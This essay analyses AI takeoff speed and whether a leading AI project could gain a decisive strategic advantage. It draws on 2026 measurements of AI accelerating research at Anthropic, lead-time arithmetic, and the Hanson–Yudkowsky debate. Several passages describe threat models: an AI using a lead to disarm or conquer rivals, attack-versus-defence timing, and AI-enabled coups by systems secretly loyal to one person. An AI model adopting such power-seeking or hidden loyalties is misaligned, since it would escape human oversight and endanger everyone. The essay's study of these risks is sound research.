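Early measurements were discouraging for anyone who expected an intelligence explosion. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI. When METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer models, its data lacked some of the heaviest AI users and the tasks on which programmers expected AI to help most, so it regarded its estimate of the speedup from AI as a lower bound.

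Estimates from inside the laboratories were larger and harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. METR (2026) estimated in July that AI had more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, but warned that AI may write longer code than people do, or code so marginal that nobody would have written it before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted the fourfold figure in its title, arguing that if AI were as useful as letting every employee do everything four times faster, including thinking and going to meetings, progress should have sped up more than it visibly had.

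METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, and had interviewed about fifteen people there. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

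Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

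That last guess is the most important one for the theory, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Even with full access, METR thought much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

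One alternative explanation is a change in how companies train their models. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of the four measures it examined. The best fit used separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and other models. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. People could have made this change in training without help from AI. But METR's comparison period already includes about a year of reasoning models, so they can hardly explain all of the later increase.

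If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by far more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published the day after METR's report, estimates how much more. Cotra is a METR researcher but had no part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute, so doubling overall progress through software alone requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments grows as before, the pace of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by a factor of four to nine. Faster research also exhausts easy ideas sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra estimated a factor of about ten, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's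 staff reported informally.

By that reckoning, AI already contributes most of the labour in Anthropic's software research. This would not be Bostrom's crossover, which also includes the contributions of chips, ideas and direction from people and other firms. A doubled pace also does not mean that k is above 1. Cotra points out that ideas become harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold progress at its new speed.

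Judgement may be the last part of research that AI automates. METR updated its best-known measure in November, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the tests useful. Choosing what to work on is a similar kind of task. A laboratory could speed up its coding enormously and still have to wait for a few people to decide which experiments should use its chips.

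### Forecasts after the METR report

Forecasts have moved quickly with this evidence. In 2025, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast dates only slightly. After the METR report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance.

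They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. A company would then do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. These dates are fairly close, but most of the methods rely on data from the same company, and some rely on its employees' reports of their own productivity. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and said the modelling might contain errors. They also had not worked out why their model had been so far off in August.

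Even these forecasts describe a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. In one of the models they use, by Davidson, AI reaches superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain the acceleration. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) envisages a century of technological progress within a few years. For a takeoff of minutes or days, the AI would also have to find improvements that take effect without lengthy training or experiments, or have so much spare hardware that both became very short. The measurements at Anthropic can't show whether that is possible, because they come from systems that people still help to build.

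## When a lead becomes decisive

A fast-improving AI gives its project a chance to create a singleton only if rivals cannot keep up. In Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks when a lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for complete world domination. Few leads are that large, since even a state with the best army could lose to an alliance of the others.

Bostrom first used the length of the takeoff to estimate who might gain a decisive advantage. If a takeoff lasts hours or days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, with none far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff of months or years could go either way. Each of these conclusions compares the takeoff with the *lead time*, which is how long the second-placed project needs to reach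 the leader's current position. Bostrom therefore needed an estimate of typical lead times.

### Lags in past technology races

He looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted for military or symbolic reasons. The gaps are approximate.

| Technology | First, by Bostrom's dates | Months until the other had it |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
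| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

Every gap is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. But the table has only six cases, and in all of them two superpowers were spending heavily and spying on each other. Weaker countries took much longer. Britain had a fission bomb in 1952, China in 1964 and Pakistan in 1998. The table is therefore better evidence of how soon a leader might face one serious rival than of how soon it would face many.

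Technological leads used to last far longer. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, partly by executing people who revealed it. Among Bostrom's modern examples, the closest to AI may be public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. British government cryptographers knew two of its main ideas by the early 1970s, and academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. The work needed no factories or test sites that satellites could photograph, so nobody outside knew the British were ahead.

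Bostrom doubted that the average gap could shrink to nothing. Some projects have better staff or better luck, and a rival that sees a superior method may still need many months to switch to it. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) online discussion of the chapter, one participant asked why a government with good spies couldn't just run the leader's code. Another replied that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach would lose, and that the code might not suit its computers. Modern AI adds a further difficulty, because a thief who copies a trained model's parameters has that model at once but still lacks the people and chips needed to produce the next one.

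Copying normally helps projects that are behind. Bostrom compared this to cycling, where the leader is slowed by the headwind and the riders behind are sheltered from it. A rider who drops too far back loses that shelter, and a project that falls far behind may no longer understand the leader's work well enough to use it. The leader could also stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. An AI system might be unusually good at keeping secrets, because it would have no unhappy employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

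In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads grow when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when success depends on a few crucial design choices. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors share standards and when they buy from one another. Yudkowsky added how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. AI might differ most from bombs and rockets in this respect, since a missile does not help to design the next one.

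### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose that two projects follow the same growth curve, but the second started later by a time L. If capability grows exponentially and doubles in a time d, the leader is always ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The table gives this factor for two leads and several doubling times.

| Doubling time | Lead of one month | Lead of six months |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.06 | 1.4 |
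| Three months | 1.3 | 4 |
| One month | 2 | 64 |
| One week | 20 | 67 million |

With yearly doubling, a project six months behind is a close competitor. With weekly doubling, the same six months leave it hopelessly outclassed.

Under exponential growth the ratio at least stays constant. In the equation dI/dt = I^k, that is the case k = 1. If k is 2, the formula reaches infinity at some time T. The leader's capability at time t is then 1/(T − t). The follower's curve reaches infinity later by L, so its capability is 1/(T + L − t), and the ratio between them is

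1 + L/(T − t)

If the lead is again six months, the leader is ahead by a factor of only 1.1 five years before T. The factor is 2 six months before T, 7 one month before, and more than 180 on the last day. The follower is still six months behind, but a gap that hardly mattered for years has become enormous.

When k is below 1, the leader's relative advantage shrinks over time, although the follower never catches up. If k is 0.5 and capability initially grows at 100 per cent a year, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.44 times as capable as the follower after one year, 1.16 times after five and 1.09 times after ten.

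Bostrom imagined a one-year takeoff in which a project needs nine months to reach crossover, the point where the AI contributes most of the effort to improve itself, and only three more to reach a level far above all of humanity combined. A leader with a six-month head start would finish three months before its rival reached crossover. The leader would gain a decisive advantage even though the two takeoffs overlapped.

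He also gave a simple growth model in which capability doubles every 18 months before crossover and then accelerates, growing a thousandfold in the next 17.9 months. If a rival follows the same path six months later, the leader is about 1.26 times as capable as the rival at its own crossover, and about 260 times as capable by the end of its thousandfold growth.

Yudkowsky defended a much shorter timescale in 2008. He argued that an AI able to improve itself explosively would probably need either fewer than 10^15 consecutive computing operations or more than 10^19, because the range between them is narrow compared with the whole range of possibilities. On a two-gigahertz processor, 10^15 operations take about six days and 10^19 take about 160 years, so the takeoff would last less than a week or more than a century. In the second case, a faster AI would overtake the slow one. Yudkowsky called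 this "a pretty naive version" of the argument.

Hanson objected that such a timescale is implausibly short compared with the leads that teams usually have and the time that others need to react. If growth takes years and the best team is a few months ahead, its rivals can copy it, buy from it or persuade a government to step in. He put the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and understood Yudkowsky to put it at more than 10 per cent.

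Hanson was right to distrust the calculation, which treats the length of a takeoff almost as a random number and leaves out everything known about how long research takes. But if k is above 1, only the last part of the takeoff has to fit inside the leader's lead. His point about reaction times holds up better, since a takeoff that began slowly would give other people years to notice it.

All these formulas leave out contact between the projects. Grace pointed out that, before crossover, most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving at a similar rate. On that view, a large gap is unlikely until the leading system does most of its own research.

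### Lead times in 2026

The leading American AI companies were very close in capability in the spring of 2026. In data up to May, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's best model at about 159 on its capabilities index and the best models from Google and Anthropic between 156 and 157. The margins of error overlapped, so one could not tell from the index which company was ahead. Epoch AI also found that an eight-point gap between open-weight and closed models corresponded to about four months, and at that rate a three-point gap would correspond to about six weeks.

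Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were a few months further back. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached a major open-weight model's score and the day that open-weight model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, was 64 days behind when it was released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release. Earlier lags were similar. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

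*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks, but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate for tasks that nobody has prepared the model to do.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supplies both numbers that the exponential formula needs. It used METR data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months. For closed models, the length doubled every 5.5 months. The formula gives 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, which matches the report's figure. With the same lag, the factor would be 21 if the doubling time fell to a month, and more than half a million if it fell to a week. But the open models were improving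 faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months, so on this measure they were catching up.

These comparisons cover only publicly available models. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. A company that wanted to turn a lead into power would have good reason to stop releasing its best systems, and the published gap would then no longer measure the lead that matters.

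A result in theoretical computer science gave a rare glimpse of unreleased models. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long any computer must take to solve certain logic problems. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared within about a day and presented a refutation by an internal Claude model, which had found the core algorithm on 16 October. Samoilova's *OpenAI and Anthropic Models Simultaneously Refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026), an article for the Russian science site N + 1, reported that the two models had reached the result independently.

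So neither company was far ahead of the other in this kind of mathematics. The dates may make them look closer than they were, because a company that already has a result can publish as soon as a rival does. Two systems equally good at proofs might also differ greatly in their ability at hacking or AI research.

Small leads can also grow. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its nearest rival, then works at double its old pace for a year while the rival's pace stays the same. The leader makes 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival makes 12, so the lead grows from two months to 14. METR thought Anthropic had reached double its old pace, but it also found faster progress across all developers together, so rivals may be speeding up too.

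### From capability to power

An AI's score is a poor guide to what its owner can do to other people. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using OpenAI's paper, that for any input that fits in a computer's memory, the new algorithm is no better than trying every possibility. The refutation was a major discovery, but the algorithm gave OpenAI no practical advantage over anyone.

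The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in a guest essay for Grace's discussion that small groups with better technology usually lose to large ones, either because they sell the technology, which is worth more when many people use it, or because the rest of the world catches up. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

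A factor of 10,000 is a little over 13 doublings. At one doubling every 5.5 months, Mozilla's estimate for closed models, a project would need a lead of six years. At one doubling a week, it would need three months. Task length is not the same as productivity, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows how much Christiano's conclusion depends on growth staying slow. The lead required also depends on the budget, since a company that spends 100 billion dollars needs to become only 100 times as productive to reach the same output.

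One participant replied that a project would not have to outproduce the world if it could defeat the world's armies or steal faster than others produced. Christiano thought it much more likely that states would seize the property of a rich AI company than that the company would rob everyone else and get away with it. He worried more about a sudden change in what is valuable. If AI research became most of what mattered, a firm with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might then hold 90 per cent. He thought this unlikely too, especially if people saw the change coming.

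Another participant offered the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as a case in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others answered that European diseases had contributed greatly to the defeats and that many local people had fought on the Spanish side. But the alliances may make the example more relevant, because an AI might also gain power by advising one side in a human war, and would then need few weapons of its own.

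Unless the leader can rely on such allies, it has to build what it designs. Even a perfect design for a missile defence gives no protection until the system is built, and construction is slow and hard to hide. Software for breaking into enemy networks takes much less time to produce, so a lead in hacking could give the leader power sooner than a lead in engineering.

Governments can intervene if they know what is happening. Bostrom expected them to nationalise promising projects at home and to steal or destroy those abroad. But governments might miss the signs. In 1939 the physicist Leó Szilárd had to work through a colleague to get Albert Einstein's signature on a letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, and Roosevelt remained sceptical even when the project had reached full size. News of a slow takeoff would get out. A takeoff lasting months could remain secret, and one lasting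 a few days might be over before anyone outside the project understood it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, replaced the capability ratio with a comparison of times. In their simplest model, two AIs go through equally long takeoffs. The leader then prepares an attack and the follower a defence. Only one AI survives if

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the follower is 10 days behind the leader and needs 15 days to prepare its defence, so it is ready on day 25. The leader wins if its attack takes 20 days, but both survive if it takes 30. The length of the takeoff doesn't affect the result, because it delays both equally.

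This need not contradict Bostrom's emphasis on takeoff speed, because he was concerned with how capable the leader becomes during the lag. A leader whose capability has grown a thousandfold should need less time to prepare an attack, and in the model a shorter attack time makes a single winner more likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein considered someone who expects a lag of months and attacks and defences that take days. The probabilities they chose for that person gave at least a 92 per cent chance of a single winner. Companies currently lag one another by weeks or months, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the attack time, for which there is no evidence. The model also assumes that the two AIs cannot make a deal, and it leaves out armies, police and everyone else who might resist.

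A leader could also take over its own country first. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove an old safeguard against coups, the need for many people to cooperate. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, but AI systems that replace them might be loyal to one person, perhaps secretly. A few people inside a company or government might also be the only ones with access to the most capable models. Such a group would need an advantage over the defenders of one state, which is much easier to gain than an advantage over the whole world, though it would still face other countries afterwards.

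Davidson took up that last step in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). A country that leads in AI might come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. Countries' shares of output stay the same if they all grow exponentially at the same rate, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the leader's share keeps rising, for the same reason that the ratio explodes when k is above 1. This route is slower than a cyberattack and far more visible. Other countries would own most of the world's land and minerals, and could refuse to sell them or try to stop the leader while they still could.

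### The American nuclear monopoly

Even a leader with a decisive advantage might not use it. Bostrom's test case was the American nuclear monopoly. Some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, wanted the United States to threaten or launch a first strike to stop other countries from building their own bombs. The American government's proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan, was gentler, but it would have removed the great powers' veto over punishing violators. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union's opponents could easily have outvoted it.

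It is uncertain whether the United States had a decisive advantage. A participant in Grace's discussion pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, in 1941 and 1942. The Americans had few bombs at first and would have had to fly them past strong air defences. A strike might only have provoked Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. If the advantage was not decisive, American restraint is weak evidence of how a country would behave if it could be sure of winning.

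Bostrom gave several reasons why people might hold back from using a decisive lead, and argued that each could be weaker for an AI. Most people and governments value additional resources less the more they have. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of becoming ten times larger, but an AI whose goals lack these diminishing returns might take such a risk. People also obey moral rules, play social roles and hesitate before an irreversible act whose results they can't foresee. An AI might have no such rules, and a superintelligent one might foresee the results much better.

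Conspirators must also fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power and exclude the rest, 35 of the 60 can do the same to the other 25, and a still smaller faction may then turn on the rest of the 35. Each member therefore has a reason to uphold the rules that protect everyone. A single AI with one set of goals would not face this risk.

These reasons to think an AI might act differently depend heavily on its goals. An AI that had learned to respect human institutions could be more restrained than Russell was. If people still controlled it, their doubts and rivalries would matter. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but the decision to use the bomb belonged to the US government. That government answered to American voters, who were then about a tenth of the world's adults, while a private laboratory would answer to far fewer people.

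AI could weaken one reason for not using a decisive lead to take over the world more than any other, whoever was in control, because it could reduce the deaths and damage involved. Conquering the world with atomic bombs in the 1940s would have killed people on an almost unthinkable scale. Bostrom imagined a lead so great that its holder could disarm every other country at the press of a button, with no deaths and almost no damage, or persuade their populations to give up their weapons. He was not sure that anyone would have a convincing moral objection if the holder meant to replace arms races with a fair and representative world government. But the rest of the world would have to trust the holder's intentions, and could do nothing if it was wrong.

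## What history suggests about one project pulling ahead

In November 2008, before they argued about AI itself, Hanson and Yudkowsky spent about two weeks debating whether any small group had ever used a self-improving process to leave everyone else behind. A precedent would make a local takeoff seem less strange, while anyone who predicted one for AI without a precedent would have to explain what was new.

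### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, and occasionally a set of tools improves in a circle, each making the next better. These bursts of improvement usually end quickly. Hanson counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool's managers think they have found tools that could produce another. They plan to sell a few minor patents, keep the main improvements to themselves and use each generation of tools to build the next, until their costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

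The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Although few people had understood so early what computers could do, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without displacing anyone.

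Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed some big idea, and doubted that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped him much. A useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users. If that makes UberTool's plan unreasonable, Hanson asked, why should anyone expect the same plan to work for a small team of AI minds?

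As Yudkowsky pointed out, Engelbart is an imperfect test because he never tried to hoard his inventions or take over anything. Yudkowsky agreed, though, that a secretive Engelbart would have failed too. It is more telling that the tools did not make even Engelbart's own team radically better at improving tools.

### What widens or narrows a lead

Hanson then asked, more generally, how much better the best product will be than the second best when several firms are developing the next lawnmower or mobile phone. He listed fifteen factors, of which the following matter most for AI.

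| Factor | Effect on the leader's margin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal resources | Wider | Competitors with different means get different results |
| Cumulative advantage | Wider | Earlier wins bring resources for later ones |
| "Grab it first" | Wider | The first to seize a resource can hold it for much less than it is worth |
| Lumpy design | Wider | Quality depends on a few crucial choices, so one good choice counts for a lot |
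| Many competitors | Narrower over second place, wider over the average | More attempts produce more very good ones |
| Mutual dependence | Narrower | The winner's gains are also its suppliers' gains |
| Information leaks | Narrower | Competitors copy the best |
| Shared standards | Narrower | Competitors can understand and use what leaks |

Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added other factors, such as how differently the competitors are built. So they almost entirely agreed about the effect each condition would have, but disagreed about which conditions would hold for AI.

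Hanson used the list to explain why some great innovations in history produced more unequal results than others. The form of life that now covers the Earth seems to have wiped out every trace of any other. Farming and industry produced much less unequal results, mainly, he thought, because people could learn what their competitors were doing and shared enough standards to use what they learned. He considered this a good sign for the future, and argued that anyone who feared one competitor would dominate the next great innovation should promote the factors that narrow gaps between competitors. Leaks and shared standards are partly a matter of choice, since a laboratory can publish its work.

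The pattern is less comforting for people who do not adopt the new way of life. Copying kept farmers roughly level with one another, but it did little for hunters who kept hunting. Hanson himself says that farmers displaced hunters, and that Britain dominated much of the world for a time after starting the Industrial Revolution.

Carl Shulman objected in the comments that farmers and factory owners had to work through other people, who could quarrel, leave or sell what they knew. He argued that the first project to achieve brain emulation could instead copy a few skilled people with a common ideology into a workforce of millions with exactly the same aims. Hanson replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and that a company seeking profit would choose people for their earning power, not their loyalty. His reply is fair for copies of human beings but weaker for AI systems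 that a company has trained to carry out its instructions, because they need not have human rivalries.

### Replicators and brains

Yudkowsky took his first precedent from the origin of life, since he thought the history of farming and industry was the wrong place to look. Suppose that a molecule able to copy itself had a probability of 10^−30 of forming by accident in any one place. If it then made ten billion copies, the probability of finding one in a random place would rise to 10^−20. But Yudkowsky cared more about the copying errors. Each faulty copy had a slightly different design, the better copiers multiplied, and their own errors produced designs close to theirs, which turned chance into a search. Everything now alive descends from that molecule, and it had nothing to trade improvements with because no other search was under way.

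Yudkowsky's second precedent was the human brain. In *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue from the 2008 debate, he imagined two observers who have watched evolution for billions of years but have never seen an intelligent being. The Believer predicts that brains with language will design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic finds this absurd, because evolution needs hundreds of thousands of years to do the same. He also asks why only the ancestors of humans should take off, since chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genes and so ought to be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. Even if chimpanzees were worse at everything, he argues, both sides would gain from trade under the economic law of comparative advantage. The Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than the chimpanzee's help was worth.

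Yudkowsky deliberately chose a story in which the Believer turns out to be right, and said in the comments that its main purpose was to stop readers from dismissing an idea because it sounds absurd. A story with a known ending can show that an unprecedented jump is possible, but not how likely the next one is.

He drew a more specific inference from human evolution. Natural selection pushed on the human line with roughly constant strength, and each further gain in intelligence did not seem to need exponentially more time. If extra intelligence became drastically harder to produce at around the human level, that history should show signs of it. In 2013 Yudkowsky refined the argument in *New report*. He took the growth of our ancestors' brains as evidence that additional brain tissue had brought increasing benefits for survival and reproduction, presumably because evolution had improved its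 wiring, and not as a direct measure of how intelligence rises with brain size. Even the refined version depends on what the larger brains were for. The Skeptic in the dialogue suggests that they merely attracted mates, in which case their growth would be weak evidence of the returns to intelligence.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, objects that the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading about what could come next. Humans have symbolic language and technology that accumulates over generations, and chimpanzees have neither. Vinding considers this a step from zero to one, which nobody can take a second time. A more intelligent machine would be better at things people already do. The objection counts against assuming that every further increase in intelligence brings another complete takeover. But it does not rule out a different kind of zero-to-one step. For example, software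 can copy a skill exactly into a million other systems overnight, which no human can do with other people.

Hanson accepted Yudkowsky's history but explained it differently. He thought life gained its vast lead over non-life, and humans over other animals, mainly because innovations could hardly spread across those boundaries. Chimpanzees cannot copy human genes, but people can adopt good ideas that others invented. On this reading, the human brain is a precedent for one AI project pulling ahead only if other projects find it nearly as hard to learn from the leader as chimpanzees find it to learn from us.

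These takeovers also differ from the one Yudkowsky feared. He himself remarked that evolution took over the world, rather than the first replicator, of which few copies remain. Its descendants have been eating one another ever since. Humans came to dominate other animals without any person or tribe gaining control of all other people. Both cases are therefore better precedents for AIs displacing people than for one AI ruling the other AIs. They would fit a multipolar outcome in which many AIs compete and humans matter about as much as chimpanzees do today.

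### Improvement that feeds on itself

Yudkowsky explained history's sudden jumps by describing several ways one improvement can lead to another. In a *cascade*, one innovation makes different ones possible. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* gives the example of farming, which made trade regular. Trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing. An *insight* is a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. In a *cycle*, the output of a process becomes its next input, and the same step repeats.

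His example of a cycle was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction keeps growing if each split causes more than one further split on average, and levels off if it causes fewer. On 2 December 1942, the team pulled out the last control rod far enough to raise that average to 1.0006. The neutron count then doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, so the count doubled 14 times and grew about 16,000-fold. If the average had been 0.9994, the reaction would have leveled off.

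A self-improving AI might have a threshold like the one at which the chain reaction in Fermi's nuclear pile became self-sustaining, so a small change in its design could have an enormous effect. But as one commenter noted, Fermi had a powerful theory, and he used it to calculate in advance which layer of the pile would make it critical. Nobody has such a theory for AI. The pile also isn't evidence about whether one project would pull ahead, because if two projects grow exponentially at the same rate, a head start gives the leader only a constant ratio over the other.

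The remaining mechanism is *recursion*, the loop in Good's argument. *Recursion, Magic* works through two programs that improved themselves and still got nowhere much. An optimizing compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, so a programmer can run it on itself. Usually this helps only once, since the faster compiler still applies the same methods. Yudkowsky also considered a compiler that never has time to try all its methods. If it makes itself 20 per cent faster, it can use the extra time to find a little more, for a total of 24 per cent, then 24.8 per cent. The gains add up to

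1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25

so it never becomes more than 25 per cent faster than it was at the start.

The other program was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It worked with rules of thumb that it could revise, including its rules for making revisions. It became champion of the war game Traveller without having played against a human. Then it ran out of useful changes to make, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky concluded that it lacked the insight to tell which changes were worth trying. Hanson had made nearly the same point earlier that year, when he wrote that an AI able to change everything about itself might not have the wisdom to do it usefully.

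Yudkowsky's explanation of Engelbart's failure follows from this. The mouse made it easier to edit text but did not improve the brain that had to think of the text. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much mental work went into using the typewriter, a tool he expected to make people 20 per cent more productive would make them only 2 per cent more productive. His team also got most of its technology from outside. If a group creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses and becomes 50 per cent better at creating it, its total progress speeds up by only 0.5 per cent. Yudkowsky wrote that it would have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

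Hanson thought this underrated computers. He asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as recursive, when everything people learn to modify helps them improve other things. He was right that ordinary tools have long helped people make better tools. But Yudkowsky was asking how much of this feedback one group can capture, and on that question his arithmetic explains Engelbart's case better than a shortage of small insights does.

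The result is very different for an AI laboratory that does most of its own research. If it creates half of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement speeds up the total by 25 per cent, and some of that can go into the next improvement. Cotra's estimate that AI already contributes most of the labour in Anthropic's software research suggests that Engelbart's failure is a poor guide to what such a company can do. His dependence on suppliers is still relevant, because AI laboratories also need other firms' chips and electricity, and a secret improvement in software does not improve a supplier's factory.

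Yudkowsky thought that races would become less stable as projects brought more of this supply chain in-house. He guessed that even the Soviet Union could not have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because it would have had no factories to make more. A machine that could build anything, including copies of itself, would be far more dangerous. But he allowed that several countries might approach such a machine at about the same time. One might have robots that make 90 per cent of their own parts when its rivals' robots make 80 per cent, so no single country would suddenly have the complete machine. Speed would strain this balance most, because a 50-minute lead would give emulations running at 10,000 times human speed almost a year of extra work.

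### Which past is relevant?

By this point Hanson and Yudkowsky had described the same events in two different vocabularies, and much of the rest of their exchange was about how to choose between them. Hanson compared the problem to describing a hammer. Its length and the weight of its head matter for knowing how hard it hits, while its texture and colour matter for hanging it on a wall as decoration. Neither description is deeper, and each is useless for the other purpose. For AI he chose the concepts that economists use to study growth, because thousands of researchers had tried them on other cases over decades. He warned that new concepts are very easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar things before applying them to the distant future.

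Yudkowsky replied that one has to ask why a past pattern held. A person can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed other people, or from knowing that it contains a poison that stops nerves from controlling muscles. Only the second kind of reasoning would help predict what hemlock does to a creature whose nerves worked differently. Human brains had stayed much the same throughout the history of technology, so a trend from that period might not hold if brains changed. If engineers thought a million times faster, he would expect technology to advance faster, whatever the past trend, though he did not claim to know how much faster.

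Hanson tried to test against the historical record Yudkowsky's claim that history enters a new epoch when something improves the process of improvement itself, as sex did for evolution and science did for people. If so, Hanson argued, the largest accelerations in growth should coincide with such changes, but they do not seem to. Growth accelerated by similar factors with the first humans, with farming and with industry. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming but can hardly have caused it, since few people could write and what they wrote was little use to farmers. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that networks of specialists had made the difference.

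Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. A new kind of wolf that was 20 per cent better at hunting but needed 10 per cent more food would replace the old kind. The same supply of prey would then support fewer wolves, so the population would fall even though the design had improved. Similarly, farming could be important because it eventually led to writing and full-time specialists, not because it multiplied the number of people. He added that improvements to the process of improvement are rare, so most of the historical record must consist of other things.

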